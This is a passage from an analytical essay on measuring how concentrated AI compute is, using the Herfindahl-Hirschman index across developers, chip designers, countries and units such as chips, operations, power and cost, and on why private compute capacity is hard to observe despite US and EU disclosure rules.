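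Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for the compute that serves their models in other companies' clouds. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude there, records all the sales as its own revenue, and gives the clouds a share, which came to $360 million in 2025. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to serve its models, and recorded only its 20 percent share of the sales. It has received no share since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI follows the accounts, so its total for Anthropic includes this compute and its total for OpenAI probably does not.

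Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's service may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. For Anthropic, it puts the cloud-hosted part at roughly a tenth of the total in 2025, down from the quarter it had suggested in May. The table uses these figures and applies the same rule to both developers.

| Treatment of cloud-hosted inference | OpenAI (millions of H100e) | Anthropic (millions of H100e) | HHI among the five |
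|---|---|---|---|
| As each company's accounts treat it | 1.74 | 1.19 | 2,219 |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 | 1.07 | 2,233 |
| Included for both | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2,331 |

The choice of whose compute to count changes the HHI by about 100 points at most, but it has a larger effect on OpenAI's lead over DeepMind. That lead is 10 percent if the compute in Microsoft's cloud is left out and 38 percent if it is included.

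Whether to count chips that a developer cannot reassign depends on the purpose of the count. We should leave them out when measuring who could begin a large training run, but include them when measuring how many people depend on the developer's models, because a fault or hidden bias in a model would also reach the customers those chips serve. Epoch AI may make Microsoft's service a separate category if the service grows large enough, which would be clearer than assigning all of the compute to one company.

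### Investors

A company that owns part of a rival profits when the rival does well, so it has less reason to compete. The ordinary HHI treats the two companies as fully independent. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI that accounts for such stakes.

It follows from the Cournot model with one change. Suppose firm 1 is entitled to a fraction α of firm 2's profits but has no say in how firm 2 runs its business. When firm 1 sells one more unit, the price falls slightly on its own sales and also on firm 2's, and firm 1 now bears a fraction α of that second loss. It stops expanding when

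P + P′(q₁ + αq₂) = c₁

Its markup is therefore (s₁ + αs₂)/ε instead of s₁/ε. Firm 2 has no stake in firm 1, so its markup is still s₂/ε. Weighting each markup by the firm's share gives

average markup = (s₁² + s₂² + αs₁s₂)/ε

The expression in brackets is the modified HHI. It equals the ordinary HHI plus a term for the stake.

If each firm has half the market and α is 30 percent, the ordinary HHI is 5,000 and the stake adds 0.3 × 50 × 50, or 750 points. In the earlier example, where two clouds each had costs of $40 per unit, the price was $60 and a merger raised it to $70. A 30 percent stake would raise it to about $62. The cloud that holds the stake would cut its output from 20 units to 15.6, because it loses less when customers go to its rival.

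The modified HHI is much higher if firm 1 also makes all of firm 2's decisions while still receiving only 30 percent of its profits. A dollar of profit at firm 1 is then worth as much to firm 1 as $3.33 of profit at firm 2, so it has an incentive to raise firm 2's prices and drive customers to itself. This adds s₁s₂/α, or 8,333 points, and brings the modified HHI to about 14,100. The index can exceed 10,000 because partial ownership with full control can create a stronger incentive to raise those prices than a merger, in which the owner would care equally about both firms' profits.

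Google's stake in Anthropic fits the formula best of the stakes in AI companies, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic are direct rivals. Court filings in early 2025 put the stake at 14 percent, with no voting rights or board seat. If it were still that size, it would add about 70 points (0.14 × 25.8 × 19.4) to the HHI of 2,219 among the five developers. The true effect on Google's incentives is probably larger, because the formula leaves out the rent Anthropic pays Google. Through that rent, Google keeps part of the money when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

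Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 27 percent when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon had by then committed $8 billion to Anthropic. Neither stake would add to the index for the five developers in the table, since Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Both would count if the table included the models these companies train themselves. But Microsoft and Amazon are mainly suppliers to the developers they invested in, and the modified HHI was not designed to measure relationships between suppliers and customers. Those relationships raise the question of foreclosure, which is whether Amazon, for example, would favour Anthropic when other developers want the same chips.

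Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and in several competing developers, including OpenAI. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. An investor with stakes in two rivals may prefer that they not undercut each other. O'Brien and Salop's general formula accounts for this by giving each firm a weight for its rivals' profits. The weight depends on how much of each firm the common investors own and how much influence they have over its managers. The formula would also count the large fund managers that hold shares in Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as common investors.

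The method's main weakness is that it depends on estimates of shareholders' influence. The size of a stake may be public, but it takes judgement to decide whether a shareholder with 5 percent affects how a company sets its prices, and economists disagree about it. Stakes also change every few months with new financing rounds. A modified HHI for AI compute would be most useful for testing particular deals, such as Google's with Anthropic.

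### States

To measure concentration by country, we add up the shares of all the companies in each country before squaring. This can only raise the index, just as a merger does. The seven owners in the earlier table are all American and together hold 78 percent of the world's AI compute, so the HHI by country of ownership is at least 6,084, compared with 1,253 by company for the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each owned. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates made up about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Including them brings China's share to 8 or 9 percent and adds fewer than 100 points to the index by country. At the top of the estimated range, most of China's compute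 would be smuggled, but American companies would still own many times as much.

The owner's nationality is only one way to assign a chip to a state. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the country where the data centre stands, the home country of the cloud company that runs it, and the home country of the chip's designer. The host country can inspect the building or cut off its electricity, the cloud company's home government can order the company to stop serving a customer, and the chip designer's home government can block further shipments of chips.

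The owner, user and location of AI compute can each point to a different country. Oracle, for example, rents AI compute to Chinese customers, including ByteDance, reportedly from data centres outside China. American companies design and own the chips, a Chinese company uses them, and they may be in a third country. They would count towards the US total in Epoch AI's data, the third country's total in a census by location, and China's total in a count by user. The US government has the most ways to end the arrangement, but ByteDance benefits from the compute for as long as it continues.

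Nobody has a complete count by location. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't cover it, and Epoch points out that American hyperscalers often build abroad. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) gives partial figures, with the United States holding roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China around 15 percent. Those shares give an HHI between 5,850 and 5,950, depending on how the remaining 10 percent is divided among other countries. This is close to the HHI by ownership, although China's share is considerably larger by location. The two sources cover different machines at different dates, so the difference between China's shares can't be used to estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

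Location matters to scientists because they often depend on public supercomputers in their own country. Bianchini and colleagues also used the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, to track each country's supercomputing capacity from 1995 to 2024, and found that it was becoming concentrated in a handful of countries. Countries with more capacity published more of the breakthrough papers that combine AI with supercomputing. Rich countries with strong universities would probably have more of both anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that a new supercomputer would produce more breakthroughs.

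Counts by state depend on whether the European Union is treated as one holder or as separate countries. Its members have a joint supercomputing programme with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. If researchers in one member state can use a machine in another, it makes sense to count the EU as one holder. National governments may be the better unit when the question is who can regulate a data centre or cut off its power.

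Several governments want more compute under national control. Nvidia calls its sales to such projects "sovereign AI" and says they made up 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Epoch AI notes that the term has no clear definition, and that governments generally promote the projects while companies, often local neoclouds, own them. These projects reduce concentration by location and by owner, but not by chip designer, since the chips are Nvidia's. A French company that buys them no longer depends on an American cloud, but it still needs, in effect, American permission to buy more.

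Akimitsu found a similar gap between companies and countries in a count of frontier models. The HHI for model releases by company was about 490 in 2025. The HHI by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though he notes that the 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in his sample and American ones released 68. Those shares give an HHI by country of between 4,040 and 4,150, more than eight times the HHI by company.

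This index counts each model once, whether it took a few hundred chips to train or a hundred thousand. Partly for that reason, China leads in releases with 48 percent, although its companies own less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. The HHI is above 4,000 in both cases, so it does not show that the leading country has changed. Chinese models also accounted for about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026. Many of them are free to download, so much of that usage may have run on American-owned chips. The United States could restrict access to those chips, but recalling a model that people have already copied would be much harder.

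## What the shares are shares of

During 2025 the HHI among the five frontier developers rose by 24 points, and Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 would have added 128. Choosing a different total or unit changes the index far more. The same five developers score about 2,220 if we measure their shares of their combined compute, and about 325 if we measure their shares of the world's running compute. In an index of chip designers, Nvidia alone contributes about 2,300 points if we count chips and about 7,400 if we count revenue.

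### The total

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 28 percent of the compute that the five developers used at the end of 2025. They were only 11 percent of the roughly 16 million H100e that Epoch AI takes as its reference figure for all the AI compute then running. Moving to the larger total shrinks every developer's share by the same factor, so one index converts directly into the other:

HHI in the larger market = HHI within the group × (group's joint share)²

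The five used 38.3 percent of the running compute, and 2,219 × 0.383² is 325.

That figure is calculated as if the other 62 percent were split among countless tiny users. Epoch AI has not broken this share down, but thinks it probably includes smaller developers of language models, companies running freely available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Even if users as large as OpenAI held all of it, the index would rise to only about 970. The missing breakdown therefore affects the index much less than the choice between the two totals does.

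Antitrust law uses the hypothetical monopolist test to decide where a market ends. In the test, one hypothetical company controls every product in the proposed market and raises the price slightly, usually by 5 percent. If so many customers would switch to something outside the market that the increase would lose money, the boundary is too narrow.

Whether a monopolist would gain from a 5 percent price increase depends on its profit margin. Suppose compute rents for $100 a unit and costs $40 to supply. The increase raises the profit on each unit from $60 to $65, so the monopolist breaks even if it loses 7.7 percent of its sales. Large training clusters could well count as a separate market under this test, since chips scattered over many small data centres can't replace them. The market for smaller jobs is much wider.

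The five frontier developers mostly use compute and sell access to models, so the test applies to their customers. A company that needs the most capable model for difficult programming work may have no alternative outside these five, in which case the narrow boundary is about right. For routine tasks, many customers could switch to a cheap Chinese model, so a market of five American developers leaves out competitors.

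The narrow index also depends heavily on which companies are listed. Microsoft and Amazon train large models too, with unknown amounts of compute. If each used as much as SpaceXAI, adding them would lower the index from 2,219 to 1,679, below the American threshold of 1,800, without any change in who holds the chips.

The larger total suits someone who worries about control of a scarce resource, and who therefore has reason to count every chip that could be redirected. Customers cannot rent the chips Meta uses to rank advertisements, so they would not count them as a substitute, but Meta could reassign them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, many recommendation systems now run on large transformer models, the same type of model that underlies chatbots, so the hardware suits both. For assessing control, the developers' joint share of 38 percent is more informative than an index of 325,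 which is equivalent to 31 equal users.

### The unit

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. That share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The page also lists each chip model by quarter, with its number of units, rated operations, power and typical price. The next table adds up those estimates from 2022 to the end of September 2025, the last quarter with complete data for every designer.

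| Designer | Chips (percent) | Rated operations (percent) | Chip power (percent) | Purchase cost (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47.5 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 80.3 |
| Google | 27.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 7.1 |
| Amazon | 15.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| AMD | 4.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Huawei | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| **HHI** | 3,310 | 4,570 | 4,470 | 6,570 |

Amazon's shares of power and cost are slightly too low because the data include neither figure for its oldest chips. All four columns describe the same hardware, yet the index by cost is almost twice the index by number of chips.

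Most of the difference between shares of operations and shares of cost comes from prices. Nvidia's customers paid an average of about $21,500 per H100e over this period. Epoch AI values Google's TPUs at what Google paid Broadcom and other suppliers, which was about $7,200 per H100e. Nvidia's price includes a large profit, whereas Google does not charge itself a profit on chips it uses in its own data centres. If we value Google's and Amazon's chips at Nvidia's average price per H100e, Nvidia's share of the total cost falls from 80 to 66 percent, close to its share of operations.

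Analysts estimate that Nvidia receives 86 percent of accelerator revenue, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 7,396 points. That estimate fits this explanation, because Google and Amazon sell few chips to other companies. Nvidia's share of the cost column would be 89 percent if both companies were left out.

Revenue is the better unit for measuring who profits from selling chips, but a poor one for measuring who supplies the computing power people use. A designer that charges a third of Nvidia's price for the same computing power gets only a third of the weight. A change in prices alone can also shift the shares. Epoch AI plans to adjust the TPU prices it uses, now that Google's chips also go to outside buyers such as Anthropic. If those buyers pay more than Google does, Nvidia's share by cost will fall even if Nvidia sells as much as before.

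### Rated operations and useful work

The H100e measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80, according to Epoch AI, but its rated speed is the same, so it also counts as one H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, has only 15 percent of the H100's rated speed. Chinese customers still paid around $12,000 for one, roughly half the price of an H100. They had few alternatives, but the H20 also has a large amount of fast memory.

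Memory matters most in inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. One read can serve many users, but the arithmetic units are still often idle until the data arrives. A model too large for one chip also needs several chips that exchange results quickly. Training keeps the arithmetic units busier, so rated operations are a better guide to who can train a large model than to how many people can use it.

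In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models on long tasks with many steps. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the first figure is based on Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations.

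The average H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for this work (4.6 divided by 2.6). Suppose an owner began the year with 20 percent of both the world's H100e and its inference capacity, and kept its H100e share by buying more of the same old chips. Its share of inference capacity would fall to 11 percent. Its contribution to an inference-based HHI would fall from 400 points to about 130, while its contribution to an H100e-based HHI would stay at 400.

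The gap between individual systems can be much wider. Artificial Analysis tests hardware by replaying the work of real coding agents and measuring how many a system can serve at once with fast enough responses for each. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 system and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. The GB300 chip counts as only 2.5 H100e by rated operations.

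If two companies each owned 100,000 H100e, one in H200s and the other in GB300s, the HHI based on H100e would be 5,000. But on this benchmark the second company could serve 94 percent of the agents, and the HHI based on agents served would be about 8,900. This result needs some caution, because Nvidia helped develop the benchmark, according to Forkast, and because a system gets no credit for extra agents it serves slightly too slowly. The older chips would look far better on jobs that don't need fast responses.

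No one has yet published shares of inference capacity for every designer or owner, so we can't say whether the HHI would be higher or lower on this measure. Companies that bought the newest systems would have larger shares of inference capacity than of H100e. A company with a large but ageing fleet could have a high share of H100e and still struggle to serve a popular agent.

### Electrical power

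Megawatts are a practical unit because developers and data-centre builders often state their plans in them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is 36 percent by power and 46 percent by H100e. Part of that difference may arise because Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses in large numbers, supplies less rated compute per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the power figure for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate, so the difference could also be an error.

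For chip designers, the concentration index is almost the same whether shares are measured by power (4,470) or by operations (4,570), because the average Nvidia chip and the average Google chip do about the same rated work per watt. Power is less reliable for comparing fleets of different ages. A megawatt of Nvidia's A100s, from 2020, supplies about 790 H100 equivalents, while a megawatt of its B200s supplies about 2,100. Measuring by power therefore gives an owner of A100s about 2.7 times as much weight as an owner of B200s for the same rated work.

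Measuring compute by power can also understate growth. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2025, but its computing capacity grew more than fourfold because the chips it added were more efficient. Analysts must check what a power figure includes. According to Epoch AI, the chips' power ratings add up to about half of what a data centre draws, because servers, networking and cooling need electricity too. Comparing the power of one company's chips with that of another's whole site would roughly double the second company's apparent size.

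Megawatts are a sensible unit when electricity is the scarce input, for instance when several developers want the same grid connection. A company with a large power supply can expand its computing capacity by replacing old chips with better ones, without building another site. Its megawatts then predict its future capacity better than its current H100e do.

### Installed chips and new ones

A concentration index can be calculated from the installed stock, which shows who has compute now, or from new additions, which show who is currently winning orders. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 61 percent of new capacity, measured in rated operations, and Google supplied 20 percent. The HHI for chip designers was about 4,280 when calculated from that quarter's additions and about 4,570 when calculated from all capacity shipped since 2022.

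In a mature industry the stock can lag years behind the flow, but AI compute grows so quickly that it catches up fast. If a stock grows by a factor of g in a year, and a company had a share s of the old stock and f of the additions, its new share is

(s + (g − 1)f)/g

If the stock triples over a year, the additions make up two-thirds of the year-end total. A designer with 64.5 percent of the old stock and 61 percent of the additions would then have 62 percent of the total. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth slows further, old purchases will affect the index for longer.

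A single quarter's additions can mislead, however, so a full year's would be a safer basis for claiming that competition has increased or decreased. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. If the world's additions stayed on trend, Google's share of additions rose from about 13 to 21 percent in three months, which would add roughly 250 points to its contribution to the concentration index. But its share had been almost the same, at close to 21 percent, a year earlier.

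When a legal barrier stops buyers from substituting, the chips added in one quarter can be much more concentrated than the cumulative total, as happened in China. Epoch AI's table lists about 380,000 H100e of Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market by September 2025 and 576,000 H100e of Huawei chips, which gives an index of about 5,200 for the two. In the third quarter of 2025, after the United States had banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's chips for China came to only 2,600 H100e and Huawei's to 132,000, which gives an index of about 9,600. Including smuggled chips and smaller Chinese designers would lower both figures, but buyers in China who followed the rules faced a near-monopoly that the worldwide index did not show.

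### Chips sold and chips running

Some of the chips companies have bought are still in boxes or half-built data centres. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if installation took one quarter on average, and about 12 million if it took two. Nobody knows the true average. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, but the delay between sale and use can be longer, because a chip designer can record a sale when a server maker takes the chip, before any cloud company receives it.

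| World total used (H100e) | Five developers' joint share | Their contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million, all chips sold | 31% | 208 |
| 16 million, one-quarter lag | 38% | 325 |
| 12 million, two-quarter lag | 51% | 579 |

Assuming slower installation raises the developers' calculated shares, because it lowers the estimate of total running compute while their own figures already describe running compute. The index squares those shares, so cutting the total by 40 percent multiplies the index by almost 2.8. Whether the five developers held a majority also depends on the installation lag. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that they probably had less than half of the total, and its more detailed estimates from September support that if the lag was one quarter. If the lag was two quarters, they had slightly more than half.

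The numerator and denominator should both count chips sold or both count chips running. Google's 5 million H100e were 25 percent of chips sold. If installation took three months, about 4 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI, which is also 25 percent of the 16 million running worldwide. Either way, Google contributes 625 points. Dividing the 5 million sold by the 16 million running would raise that to 977 points, because the numerator would include chips not yet in use. An analyst should have a reason for assuming that Google installs chips faster or slower than everyone else.

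Running compute is the right total for judging what developers can do now. Chips sold are more useful for judging what they will be able to do in six months, provided we also know who will use the chips not yet installed.

### Counting business ties

An index for AI compute can also leave out capacity. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 model providers and uses a language model to extract links between organisations in the AI industry, such as investments, partnerships and supply deals, from more than 13,000 public documents, including news articles and press releases. It reports an HHI of 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, for the computing and hardware part of this network.

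That is equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares. Measured by rated operations, Nvidia alone contributes more than 4,000 points. The index is so low because a company's share is its share of documented business ties. A deal for a few servers and a deal for a gigawatt count equally if each appears in documents from only one month. A deal that journalists mention again in another month counts again, so companies that attract attention get more weight.

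The arithmetic also limits how high such an index can go. Suppose one company supplies hundreds of others, which have no ties to each other. If each tie counts once for the supplier and once for the customer, the supplier has only half of the total, so a complete monopoly scores about 2,500. ASML would add almost nothing to the index because it has few direct customers, even though they cannot make advanced chips without its machines. Cen and colleagues note that the index tracks relationships, and expect that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

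Their network is still very uneven. The hardware slice contains 740 companies, and the top tenth hold 85.5 percent of the ties. The index is about 40 times what it would be if every company had the same number of ties. The network can show which companies many others deal with, and so where a failure or policy change might spread, but not how much compute anyone controls.

Even the direction of change is uncertain. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in the whole network is rising, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and 1/HHI have all trended upward since 2022. But 1/HHI rises when the HHI falls, so by the HHI the network has become less concentrated. Inequality can rise while the HHI falls if many small companies join the network and the largest companies' shares shrink.

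The last table matches each value to the question it can answer.

| What is counted | HHI | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five developers, as a market of their own | 2,219 | How evenly do the leading American developers divide their compute? |
| The same compute, as part of all running compute | 325 (208 to 579), with the rest unsquared | How much of the world's compute do these five direct? |
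| Designers, by number of chips | 3,310 | Whose chips are most numerous? |
| Designers, by chip power | 4,470 | Whose chips use the electricity? |
| Designers, by rated operations since 2022 | 4,570 | Whose designs supply the existing capacity? |
| Designers, by rated operations added in Q3 2025 | 4,280 | Whose designs supply the new capacity? |
| Designers, by purchase cost | 6,570 | Which designs does the money for chips go to? |
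| Designers, by accelerator revenue | at least 7,396 | Who earns the most from selling chips? |
| Companies, by documented ties in computing and hardware | 540 | Which companies do many others deal with? |

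## Why private capacity is hard to observe, and what disclosure rules have tried

Outsiders estimated nearly all the capacity figures behind these indices. The companies that own or rent AI chips know how many they have, but few publish the number. Some keep it secret, while others are not trying to hide anything but keep accounts that record only money and legal title, which do not show who uses a chip.

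### How capacity drops out of sight

When a developer reveals its compute, rivals can estimate how large its next model could be, and suppliers can see how badly it needs more chips. Anthropic listed a version of this risk in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could "gain insight" into its needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies.

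Anthropic guards its research for similar reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That evidence was about research and not necessarily chips, but the same worry gives a company a reason to hide its capacity.

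Investors can see how much large companies spend on buildings and equipment, but the total mixes AI with everything else. Amazon's annual report for 2024 shows $77.7 billion of capital spending, mainly on technology infrastructure and on its retail business's warehouses and delivery network, with no separate figure for AI. If an analyst knows only that AI chips account for between 40 and 70 percent of a company's spending, the high estimate of its chip purchases is 1.75 times the low one. Because the HHI squares market shares, the company's contribution to it then varies by a factor of about three if the market total is fixed.

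The chip designers' accounts don't identify the final owners either. As Epoch AI points out, designers record a sale when they deliver to the immediate customer, which for many Nvidia chips is a server maker. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 12, 11 and 11 percent of its revenue to three direct customers, which it called A, B and C. Any of them may be a server maker that passed the chips on to several clouds. A hyperscaler that bought through all three would not appear in this breakdown.

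Joint ventures and leases let one company use compute that another legally owns. Meta, for example, leases the buildings at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana from a joint venture it set up, in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80 percent. Anthropic relies even more on other companies' assets, and almost none of its compute would appear among its own. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

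A compute provider's financial disclosures sometimes reveal a customer's terms. According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted in May by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, and either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. At the full price, three years would cost $45 billion. By October, further deals had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini, so the May figure left out more than half of the arrangement. Accounts reveal less when capacity is sublet. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them out again, the neocloud's accounts show Microsoft as the customer.

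Local governments know where data centres are and how much electricity and water they need, but companies often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a site. The New York Times reported in 2006 that the city manager and city attorney of The Dalles, Oregon, could not talk about Google's new data centre because they had signed them. In 2021 the city went to court to keep the newspaper The Oregonian from obtaining records of Google's water use, which the city said were a trade secret. It dropped the case in late 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Water use is a poor guide to the number of chips, but local records are among the few public documents about a particular building.

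Neither Google nor Meta publishes how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. Early in 2026, Epoch AI could not say whether cloud customers, AI laboratories or other products used the most compute at the hyperscalers. The high end of its September estimate for DeepMind is still two and a half times the low end.

Chinese owners have legal reasons to disclose little about their compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and that China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list in 2022. Export controls on AI chips have since given owners another reason for secrecy, especially if their chips were smuggled and so don't appear in official sales to China. Chinese announcements also often omit the type and number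 of chips, or combine several sites into one figure. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had later lost information or been replaced with malware.

### A search for the world's AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attempts to list these systems from public sources. To qualify, a system had to have its AI chips on a single campus and, when it began operating, at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

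Pilz and colleagues started with automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster". They repeated these for each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025 and added searches by country. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of any systems on those pages, which left about 2,500 candidates after duplicates were removed. The researchers then checked the candidates by hand and added systems from the Top500, Epoch AI's database of AI models and other lists. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The final dataset has 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones. To calculate shares by country and sector, the researchers used the 470 that met stricter criteria, such as being confirmed and already in operation.

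They estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they checked this against outside estimates. The dataset's 1.2 million chips were 9 to 12.5 percent of the AI chips that manufacturers had made by 2025, and its chips at eight large companies were 14 to 16 percent of those companies' reported holdings. Coverage was higher for the most prominent systems, with a match for about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

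The dataset's uneven coverage distorts a concentration index more than low coverage alone would. If researchers could see exactly 15 percent of every company's chips, each company's share of the visible chips would equal its share of all chips. The dataset instead contains 43 percent of Meta's reported H100s, about 5 percent of Google's, none of Apple's chips and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Companies that sell or rent out chips gain from publicity about large installations, whereas Google had little reason to advertise TPUs that it kept in its own data centres.

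Uneven coverage would badly distort an index by company. Meta has 149,000 of the 340,000 chips that the dataset lists for the eight companies, a 44 percent share that would add about 1,920 points to the HHI. Outside reports of the eight companies' holdings put Meta's share at only 14 to 17 percent, which would add 200 to 280 points. Pilz and colleagues sensibly do not report shares for individual companies.

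They are more confident that ownership has moved from the public to the private sector, because the change is so large. Companies' share of capacity in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 percent. The true change may be larger, because public owners publish more about their machines than companies do. Cost explains much of the shift. Colossus 1 had about $7 billion of hardware by March 2025, while Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost $600 million each.

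This shift has made compute harder to measure. A complete list of public machines would have included most of the capacity in the dataset in 2019, but only about a sixth of it in 2025.

### Missing figures for training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It differs from a company's capacity, but regulators use it to decide which models their rules cover. Outsiders often lack even this figure. Our World in Data, a research publisher, reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no training-compute figure. Many of those are the newest leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that no developer had reported the figure for any model on a timeline of leading models, and that almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate.

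Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026). The highest is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 30-fold error in either direction would put the true figure at about 3 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁸. Bachler argues that developers should have to publish their figures, because outsiders can't tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Progress that relies on more compute is more likely to slow down, because it depends on factories and power stations that take years to build.

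Even an exact figure for a model's training compute would not reveal its developer's capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,500 H100s if it lasts 90 days and the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, but only half as many if it lasts 180 days. The developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many large models developers will release, assumes that 40 percent of AI compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. A ranking of developers by their largest training run could therefore differ considerably from a ranking by capacity.

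### American cluster reporting, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a register of large clusters. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s reach that level at their 8-bit rating, or 100,000 at their 16-bit rating.

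The threshold was far above the performance of any machine from that time in Pilz and colleagues' data. The largest they list for June 2023, the US government's Frontier, had about a seventh of the required 16-bit performance. By March 2025, Colossus 1 had about twice the requirement.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on large computing clusters and AI training runs, and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never put it into force.

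These rules would not have revealed any company's share of AI compute. A company with 800,000 H100s split evenly among 20 separate clusters would not have had to report any of them, while a company with one cluster of 60,000 would have had to file. Someone adding up the reports could also have confused owners with tenants, since a cloud company may possess a cluster that a developer uses. The reports would have gone to the government in confidence, so the public could not have calculated an index from them.

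### European documentation and energy data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, time and energy they used in training, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes it poses a systemic risk. Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above that level at about 30 in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Not all of these would fall under the Act, since developers may not offer some in Europe.

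The AI Office could divide a run's total compute by its training time to get the average rate of computation. That would set a minimum for the developer's capacity at the time, but the office still wouldn't know about the rest of the developer's chips. The documentation also stays with the regulator. Ritchie argues that companies could publish these figures almost at once because they already have to know them for regulators.

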